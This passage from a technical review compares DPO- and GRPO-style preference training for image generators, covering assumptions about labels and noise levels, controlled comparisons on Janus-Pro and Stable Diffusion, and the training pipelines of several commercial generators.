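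"Personalised" can also mean adapted to the prompt instead of the person. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) object in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* that scorers such as PickScore and HPSv3 apply one standard to every prompt. Their reward model, UnifiedReward-Flex, compares two pictures on match to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics. It writes detailed criteria to suit the prompt and can add a category, such as storytelling, before choosing the better picture.

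Two users with the same prompt and pictures would still get the same reward, whatever their tastes. An ordinary reward model can also adapt to the prompt in principle, because the prompt is one of its inputs, so the objection is to how these models behave in practice rather than to the Bradley-Terry formula.

### One label at every noise level

Diffusion-DPO assumes that the preferred picture remains better at every noise level. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how this can fail when a picture wins because of its fine details but matches the prompt less well than the other. Heavy noise hides those details, so the noisy version of the losing picture may be the better one to train towards.

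The study used automatic scorers to look for such conflicts in Pick-a-Pic. Nearly half the winning pictures scored lower on aesthetics than their losing counterparts, and about 40% scored lower on matching the prompt. Over 70% scored lower on aesthetics, CLIP's estimate of prompt match, or both.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The aesthetic score seems to be a poor guide to people's choices, since even a score unrelated to those choices would rank only half the winners lower. Two scores unrelated to each other that ranked the winner lower 50% and 40% of the time would also put 70% of winners behind on at least one.

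The proposed remedy is a reward model that can score noisy images. It reuses a diffusion model's network, which has already learned to interpret images at every noise level. Training still applies the label given to the finished images to their noisy versions, so the researchers first removed pairs with conflicting scores. They kept a pair only if the winner scored at least as high as the loser on both measures of prompt match and no more than 0.5 points lower on aesthetics. This left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs. A stricter rule on aesthetics made the reward model neglect the prompt, and a looser one made it insensitive to aesthetics.

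The fine-tuning method, latent preference optimisation (LPO), then creates new labels at each step. The generator samples several next images from the same noisy image, and the reward model scores them. If the best and worst scores are far enough apart, the images with those scores become a preference pair. Because both images come from the same noisy image, the normalising constant that D3PO's derivation omits cancels out.

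The LPO study reports better results than Diffusion-DPO with 10 to 28 times faster training, but LPO needs a reward model, which Diffusion-DPO avoids. Reinforcement learning can also wrongly treat all noise levels alike. Flow-GRPO, for example, gives every denoising step the same advantage when generating an image.

### Pictures that nobody compared

The Bradley-Terry model works best when each competitor takes part in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 language models based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, however, each output appears in only one comparison, so the network has to learn which features people like and use them to score new outputs.

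A reward model has to do this accurately for the pictures that the generator makes during fine-tuning. Offline DPO never scores new pictures, but depends on the collected pairs to cover the kinds of picture that matter. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of methods for language models, describe a theorem about this difference. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the collected outputs, the following ratio is high for a policy that often makes outputs that are rare in the data:

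$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{\mu(x\mid c)}\right]$$

Offline DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the ratio stays below a fixed limit for every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs the limit to hold only for the best policy.

Suppose 1% of the collected pictures for a prompt are paper cut-outs. A policy that makes only those cut-outs produces them 100 times as often as they appear in the data, a ratio of 100. If the data contain no cut-outs, the ratio is infinite, and no preference pair directly trains the model under DPO to make them more or less often. Online training would include any cut-outs the generator started to make, so the reward and the KL penalty would apply to them. That helps only if the reward model scores cut-outs sensibly or the penalty is strong enough.

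### When all the labels agree

If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry formula can match A's 100% win rate only with an infinite gap between their scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the best policy then never generates B, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty therefore has the least effect where raters agree most. Under the formula, raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% also takes the same increase in the score gap as raising it from 50% to 91%.

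Small samples often make people look more unanimous than they are. If 80% of people prefer A, three random raters will all choose A 51% of the time. Many image datasets have only one label per pair, which can't show any disagreement. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin on that pair grows, so the loss itself doesn't limit how large the margin gets.

A reward model learns from the same labels but usually doesn't fit them completely. Ban and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on each vote only once. If the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy makes A about 7 times as often as B, rather than never making B. Underfitting the reward model can therefore keep the generator closer to the reference model. Developers can stop DPO early for a similar effect, but DPO has no separate reward model to provide this protection.

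Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the margin a fixed target. Let $h$ be the difference between the winner's and the loser's log ratios:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)},\qquad L_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the target is 5. If the reference model makes two pictures equally often, unanimous labels give odds of 148 to 1 instead of infinite odds. In the 60/40 example, the majority's labels pull the log ratio towards 5 and the minority's towards -5. They balance at 1, so the policy favours A by 2.7 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. IPO still can't detect whether the raters belong to two camps, but its policy stays closer to an even split. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on simple problems, not image generators.

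### Assumptions by method

| Method | Labels | Raters | Noise levels | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model on pairs, with Flow-GRPO | Pairs | One shared score | Every step gets the same credit | Reward model must judge them correctly |
| Reward model on pointwise scores, with Flow-GRPO | Rating for each image | One shared score and the same use of the scale | Every step gets the same credit | Reward model must judge them correctly |
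| Diffusion-DPO | Pairs | One shared score | Final label holds at every level | Collected pairs must cover what matters |
| Adaptive-DPO | Pairs | The majority's taste is the right target | Final label holds at every level | Collected pairs must cover what matters |
| D3PO | Pairs from the current generator | One shared score | Every step towards the winner was better | People must keep judging them |
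| Diffusion-KTO | Like or dislike for each image | One shared score and similar standards for a "like" | Final label holds at every level | Labelled images must cover what matters |
| LPO | Filtered pairs, then reward model labels | One shared score | Reward model can judge each step | Reward model must judge noisy images correctly |
| EM-DPO (language models) | Several choices per rater | A few types, each with its own score | Not applicable | Collected outputs must cover what each type wants |

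## Tests of one approach against the other, and pipelines that use both

The most direct comparison of the two approaches would train one copy of the generator with DPO on a set of human preference pairs, and a second copy against a reward model fitted to the same pairs. In the main controlled tests, however, an automatic scorer also picks the winners and losers for DPO, so the tests compare training algorithms but don't show how training directly on human pairs compares with using a reward model.

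### DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro

In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro, which generates an image one token at a time, each representing a small piece of the image, much as a language model writes text. This makes the probability of a whole image easy to calculate, so neither method needs the substitutes that diffusion models require, such as denoising errors for DPO or added sampling noise for GRPO.

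Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts, the same reward models and four pictures per prompt. GRPO made its pictures during training and learned from all four. For DPO, the untuned generator made the pictures in advance, and the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures for each prompt became a preference pair. The researchers also kept compute about equal. With HPS as the reward model, DPO took 2.99 GPU hours and GRPO took 2.92. Half of DPO's time went on making pictures and less than a quarter on the training itself, so DPO loses much of its usual compute advantage when it needs new pictures.

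The in-domain test used T2I-CompBench, which also supplied the training prompts. These prompts describe objects with particular colours, shapes, textures and positions. The out-of-domain test used GenEval, whose prompts are shorter and follow a template.

| Reward used in training | In-domain, GRPO | In-domain, DPO | Out-of-domain, GRPO | Out-of-domain, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
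| HPS | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 |
| T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 |

DPO did better in-domain with every reward, by 3 to 8 points, and GRPO did better out-of-domain, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. (The paper's text gives average leads of 11.53% and 1.14%, which don't follow from these scores.) The last row is the least informative about in-domain performance, because the generator trained on the same measurements the test uses.

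Tong and colleagues conclude that GRPO generalises better. The scores for separate GenEval skills suggest something more specific. With all four rewards, DPO was better than GRPO at giving two objects the right colours, but worse at counting and at positions. The figures for HPS are typical:

| GenEval skill | Untuned | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on two objects | 63.5 | 63.0 | 70.3 |
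| Counting | 54.4 | 60.6 | 48.1 |
| Positions | 76.3 | 78.8 | 67.3 |

DPO made the generator worse at two skills and better at a third, which the overall gap of two points doesn't show. Which method scores higher also depends on the amount of data. When the researchers tripled the number of prompts, using GPT-4o to write the new ones, DPO scored 79.25 on GenEval and GRPO scored 78.21.

The number of pictures per prompt matters too. With HPS as the reward, DPO's in-domain lead nearly disappeared in the largest groups:

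| Pictures per prompt | GRPO | DPO | DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.49 | 53.90 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 51.06 | 55.17 | 4.11 |
| 12 | 51.85 | 54.39 | 2.54 |
| 16 | 51.99 | 52.85 | 0.86 |

GRPO learns from every picture in the group, so larger groups help it. DPO uses only two, and choosing them from more candidates makes their scores more extreme. Some of the top-scoring pictures will have HPS scores that are too high, which may be why DPO got worse with more than eight candidates.

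The matched budget may also have stopped GRPO early. One pass through the prompts gives 22,400 pictures. In Zhang and Liu's experiments on a flow model, GRPO had improved only slightly after 26,000 pictures but had learned many of the difficult spatial relations by 78,000. Janus-Pro works differently, but DPO's in-domain lead could partly reflect faster learning rather than a better final result.

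Picking the best of four images with HPS, without any tuning, scored 82.14 on GenEval. This was higher than any training run of either method in the first table, but it takes four times as much sampling.

### Tests on flow and diffusion models

Flow-GRPO outperformed DPO when Liu and colleagues compared them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model. Both methods used the same number of generated images per prompt, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring image in each group. In the offline version of DPO, the original model generated all the images. In the online version, the researchers updated the copy of the model used to generate images after every 40 training steps.

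Flow-GRPO did best and online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO. The ranking was similar with PickScore as the reward and on GenEval's object tasks. The researchers also tuned $\beta$ for online DPO and found that very small values could make training collapse.

They describe the update rule as the only difference between the methods, but this rule also determines how much of the feedback each method uses. Flow-GRPO's groups had 24 pictures, and DPO used only two of them. DGPO, which applies a DPO-style loss to the whole group, later scored slightly higher than Flow-GRPO on the same generator with the same types of reward. DPO's weakness in this test may therefore come from using only two pictures rather than from its logistic loss. That would also fit the Janus-Pro results, where DPO did relatively well with small groups.

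*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) tested online DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The generator made eight pictures per prompt, five automatic scorers ranked them, and the best and worst formed a training pair. The same five scorers then compared the tuned generator with the untuned one. The results are therefore good evidence that online DPO raises these scores, but weak evidence that people would prefer the tuned generator's pictures.

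That study also tested supervised fine-tuning on the preferred pictures alone. On Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, the fine-tuned generator won only 50.9% of comparisons with the untuned one, while online DPO won 74.8%. On SDXL, supervised fine-tuning made the generator worse, winning 43.1%. But in the experiments by Kang, Lim and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic's preferred pictures won 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

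The results probably differ because the pictures came from different sources. Most of Pick-a-Pic's came from better generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so copying them helped. In the newer study, the generator made the pictures itself in only 10 sampling steps, so copying them also reproduced their poor quality. DPO compares two such pictures, so some of the faults they share cancel out.

#### Separating new pictures from a new loss

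Comparing Flow-GRPO with offline DPO changes both the loss and the source of the training images. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two by classifying methods by whether they train on new or fixed images and which direction of the KL divergence they are based on.

| | New pictures | Fixed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Flow-GRPO | DPO for flow models |
| Forward KL | DiffusionNFT | FlowCPO |

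FlowCPO, Han and colleagues' own method, applies DiffusionNFT's positive and negative velocities to a fixed set of preference pairs. DPO's place in their table is disputable, because they classify it by the objective it starts from, while Li, Xu and colleagues proved that Diffusion-DPO's loss minimises a forward divergence under certain conditions.

In the main test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on pairs of its own pictures. FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval and 0.87 on text accuracy, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for DPO. Changing the loss improved the results without new pictures, which suggests that Flow-GRPO's lead over offline DPO need not come entirely from online training. With pairs from other generators, FlowCPO still had the best GenEval score, but fine-tuning on the preferred pictures alone did better on several reward scores.

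These scores may not be comparable with the 0.95 that Flow-GRPO reached on GenEval. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even published results for different versions of GRPO are often not comparable. The reported scores are 0.97 after 3,800 steps for TempFlow-GRPO and 0.95 after 5,600 for Flow-GRPO, while the GRPO-Guard team stopped training at a number of steps chosen to match Flow-GRPO. A score from an unfinished run reflects efficiency rather than how good the generator could become.

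### What a fair test would hold fixed

*ToPO* (2026) introduces a variant of DPO and compares it with Diffusion-DPO in a well-controlled experiment. For each generator and random seed, the two methods start from the same checkpoint and receive the preference pairs in the same order. They use the same batch size, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, $\beta$ and budget of 500 updates. The experiment included three matched pairs of runs. ToPO had the higher average on all five automatic scorers with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on only three of the five with SDXL.

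A test of DPO against GRPO can't copy that whole list. The same learning rate or $\beta$ has a different effect in each loss, and a GRPO update takes much more computation because it includes generating the images. A fairer test would give both methods the same total computing time and the same number of tuning runs.

Suppose researchers have 50,000 pairs labelled by people. They could tune three copies of one generator:

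1. The first copy trains on the human pairs with DPO.
2. The second uses online DPO, with a reward model that learned from the same 50,000 pairs and now labels new pictures.
3. The third uses GRPO with the same reward model.

A difference between the first two copies would come from the new pictures and the reward model that labels them. A difference between the second and third would come mainly from the loss and how many pictures it uses. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the number of pictures, the researchers could add a copy trained with a group loss such as DGPO.

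All the copies should use the same prompts and guidance settings. The reward model could also score pictures for prompts that nobody has labelled, but the researchers should measure this advantage in a separate run. The computing budget should include the time spent training the reward model.

In a comparison of reward-model training and direct preference optimisation, people should judge the images, or at least a scorer trained on different votes from those used to train the reward model. The fine-tuned models should also have drifted equally far from the original generator, since one method may look better only because it has changed the generator more. Repeating each training run with several seeds would show whether a difference of one or two points is larger than the variation between runs.

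### How developers combine the methods

Developers of large generators have to choose without such a test. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, treat DPO as the offline and GRPO as the online version of one family of methods. Several developers use both, with DPO first:

| Generator | DPO stage | Other preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | People choose the best and worst pictures | GRPO on a smaller scale |
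| Z-Image | Text and counting, with AI labels checked by people | GRPO for realism, aesthetics and instruction-following |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Distortions and visible artefacts | MixGRPO, SRPO and an in-house method |
| Wan-Image | One of several stages | ReFL, DenseGRPO and an in-house method |
| NextStep-1 | ImageReward chooses the pairs | None |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | None | GRPO-based training with several rewards, then distillation |

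The Qwen team used DPO first, for the large-scale stage, because it takes less compute, and then used GRPO for small refinements. Qwen-Image's GenEval score rose from 0.87 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.91 after reinforcement learning, a term the team applies to both methods. The largest gain was in object position, from 0.76 to 0.87. These scores don't show how much each method contributed, and they don't measure whether people like the pictures, because GenEval only checks objects.

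#### Z-Image: dividing the work by type of label

Z-Image's developers chose between DPO and GRPO according to how easy the results are to check. They used DPO first, for text and counting, and then GRPO for realism, aesthetic quality and the finer points of following instructions. People can easily check whether a sign has the requested words, so a vision-language model can propose the better image in a pair and people only have to confirm it. The developers say that pairs for style or beauty take much longer to collect because they need expert annotators. The reward model for GRPO learned from human labels, including clicks on the parts of a prompt that a picture failed to show.

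Z-Image's DPO stage began with easy prompts, such as a single word or a few objects, and moved on to complex layouts. The team also started with pairs that differed moderately, then added pairs that differed less and pairs that differed more. Curriculum DPO, by contrast, starts with the pairs furthest apart in the ranking. Z-Image's developers say their order sped up training but give no figures.

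The division is a sensible way to save annotators' time, but it may not be the best match between method and task. Some of GRPO's clearest gains in research came from checkable rewards, such as object counts and correct spelling. GRPO has caused trouble when used with learned scores for general appeal, which the generator can exploit. Z-Image's GRPO stage combines several such scores, and its developers report that combining them worked much better than using a single one.

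A later training stage can also undo an earlier one. When Ban and colleagues trained their generator on preference alone, it increasingly left out things specified in the prompt. A developer who first trains a generator to draw the right number of objects and then rewards beauty runs the same risk. Keeping instruction-following among the GRPO rewards, as Z-Image's developers did, may reduce that risk.

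The finished version, Z-Image-Turbo, had an Elo rating of 1161 on one public leaderboard, the highest of any open model there at the time. But its developers had also shortened its sampling to eight steps, using reinforcement learning in the process. Because the rating measures the whole system, it can't show whether DPO or GRPO was worth including.

#### HunyuanImage 3.0, Wan-Image and NextStep-1

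Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 went through two rounds of DPO. The first used a large set of pairs to make sampling more stable and edits more consistent, and the second used a smaller, higher-quality set to make the pictures more realistic. The main target was structural flaws, such as distorted bodies.

The team then used MixGRPO with its own reward models to improve realism, aesthetics and how well the images matched the prompt. Next, it used SRPO to correct oversaturated colours, inconsistent lighting and poor skin texture. Finally, it applied an in-house method that moved the images closer to a set of high-reward examples.

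Running DPO before the online methods is reasonable if it removes gross faults with little compute. GRPO, whose samples take more compute, can then use them to learn from differences between pictures that are already sound. The published evidence doesn't test this idea. More than 100 professional evaluators compared HunyuanImage 3.0 with HunyuanImage 2.1 on 1,000 prompts, giving the newer generator a relative win rate of 14.1%, but the two generators also differ in their architecture and original training.

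Wan-Image's developers combined DPO with ReFL, DenseGRPO and an in-house method that also uses the reward model's gradient. They report that the winning score rose by 15% to 50% over the supervised version, depending on the type of picture. This is better evidence for preference training as a whole, because it compares the same generator before and after that training, but it still doesn't show how much each of the four methods contributed. The team also found that held-out accuracy could be a poor guide to how well a reward model would train the generator, and chose its reward models using a more varied benchmark instead.

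NextStep-1, which draws pictures piece by piece, had a DPO stage of only 300 training steps. For each of about 20,000 prompts, it made 16 pictures and ImageReward scored them. The developers picked the winner at random from the top four and the loser from the other twelve. This gives less extreme pairs than always taking the best and worst, which may avoid the decline that Tong and colleagues saw with 16 pictures. Although DPO was the pipeline's only preference method, it still relied on a reward model to rank the pictures.

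To measure what each stage adds, a developer would need at least four versions of the generator: one with neither stage, one with DPO, one with GRPO and one with both. The single-method versions should get as much computing time as the combined one, since a second stage might help only because it makes training longer. Developers seldom publish such comparisons, so most of the reasons they give for their pipelines remain untested.

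### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL: several rewards, then distillation

For the next Qwen generator, the team dropped DPO. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a preference stage built on task-specific reward models and a GRPO framework, and Xu and colleagues give the details of the version called Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. For text-to-image generation, they used three reward models, all trained on pointwise scores. One judges whether the picture matches the prompt, one judges aesthetic quality, and one judges portraits. For each group of pictures, the advantage is a weighted sum:

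$$A^i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k^i-\text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

Here $R_k^i$ is picture $i$'s score from reward model $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the pictures made for the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a reward model with widely spread scores from dominating the others. The weights depend on the type of prompt, so the portrait reward counts for more when the prompt asks for a portrait.

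This normalisation can also hide an important difference. Suppose a group has two pictures, with scores of 4.5 and 2.5 for matching the prompt and 4.0 and 4.1 for aesthetics. After normalisation, the first picture's scores are 1 and -1, and the second's are -1 and 1. If the two scores have equal weight, both pictures have an advantage of zero, although the first matches the prompt much better and the second is barely more attractive. Larger groups make such exact cancellation unlikely, but small differences can still count for too much.

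Before training, the team removed prompts whose pictures all got similar total rewards, because the generator can learn little from them. This filter doesn't solve the problem in the example, where the total rewards clearly differ.

#### Guidance and timesteps

Xu and colleagues used guidance only to make the training pictures, which also reduced the computation for each update. They think the original model relies on guidance to reproduce what it has learned, which would explain why it lost styles and celebrities' faces when they trained it without any guidance.

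When Xu and colleagues trained on all 40 sampling steps of each picture, the generator began to exploit the reward models within a few iterations and the pictures deteriorated. They therefore trained on only some of the steps, mostly very noisy ones, which determine a picture's layout. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' argument that training on late steps makes it easier to exploit a scorer's bias towards certain colours or textures. But Xu and colleagues changed both the number of steps and their noise levels, so it isn't clear which change slowed the deterioration.

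The exact training loss is also uncertain. The team describes both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, but used a deterministic sampler, which suits DiffusionNFT better. "GRPO-based" may therefore mean mainly that the training compares each picture with others made for the same prompt.

#### Combining two specialists

A generator tuned to make new pictures may get worse at editing existing ones. The team therefore tuned one copy for each task and used both as teachers for a third copy, the student. The student starts as the original model and makes pictures in its usual way. At every step, training moves its velocity towards that of the teacher for the current task:

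$$L_{\text{distil}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_n\|v_\theta(x_{t_n},t_n,c)-v_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t_n},t_n,c)\|^2$$

The noisy images $x_{t_n}$ come from the student's own sampling path. If they came from the teacher's path, the student would never be trained on the slightly wrong images that its own errors produce. This stage needs no reward model, because the teacher's velocity is the target.

The teachers use guidance and the student doesn't, so the student learns to produce the guided output directly. Guidance requires running the network a second time at each step, without the prompt, and the student should be able to skip that run when it makes images.

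The team compared this student with a generator trained on both tasks and all the rewards at once. The mixed version improved on the original, but the student's pictures looked sharper and followed the prompts more accurately. This is one of the few direct comparisons of pipeline stages, but it relies on selected pictures rather than a count of human preferences.

#### What improved

In a public arena where users vote between unnamed generators, the text-to-image Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193, and the editing rating rose from 1256 to 1349. These gains correspond to expected win rates against the original of about 61% for text-to-image and 63% for editing. The text-to-image rating rose in every category of prompt, most of all in 3D modelling.

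The team's other test used Qwen-Image-Bench, which scores images with an AI model trained on labels from 80 professional artists. The overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84.

| Dimension | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Match to the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |

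Aesthetics and prompt adherence improved least, although each had its own reward model. The benchmark may define these qualities differently from the team's instructions to raters, or training may have improved something broader than the reward models were meant to measure.

The arena votes are good evidence that users prefer the final generator to the original, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward models, the choice of timesteps or the distillation. They also don't show whether Qwen was right to drop DPO, since Xu and colleagues didn't test a version of the new generator with a DPO stage.
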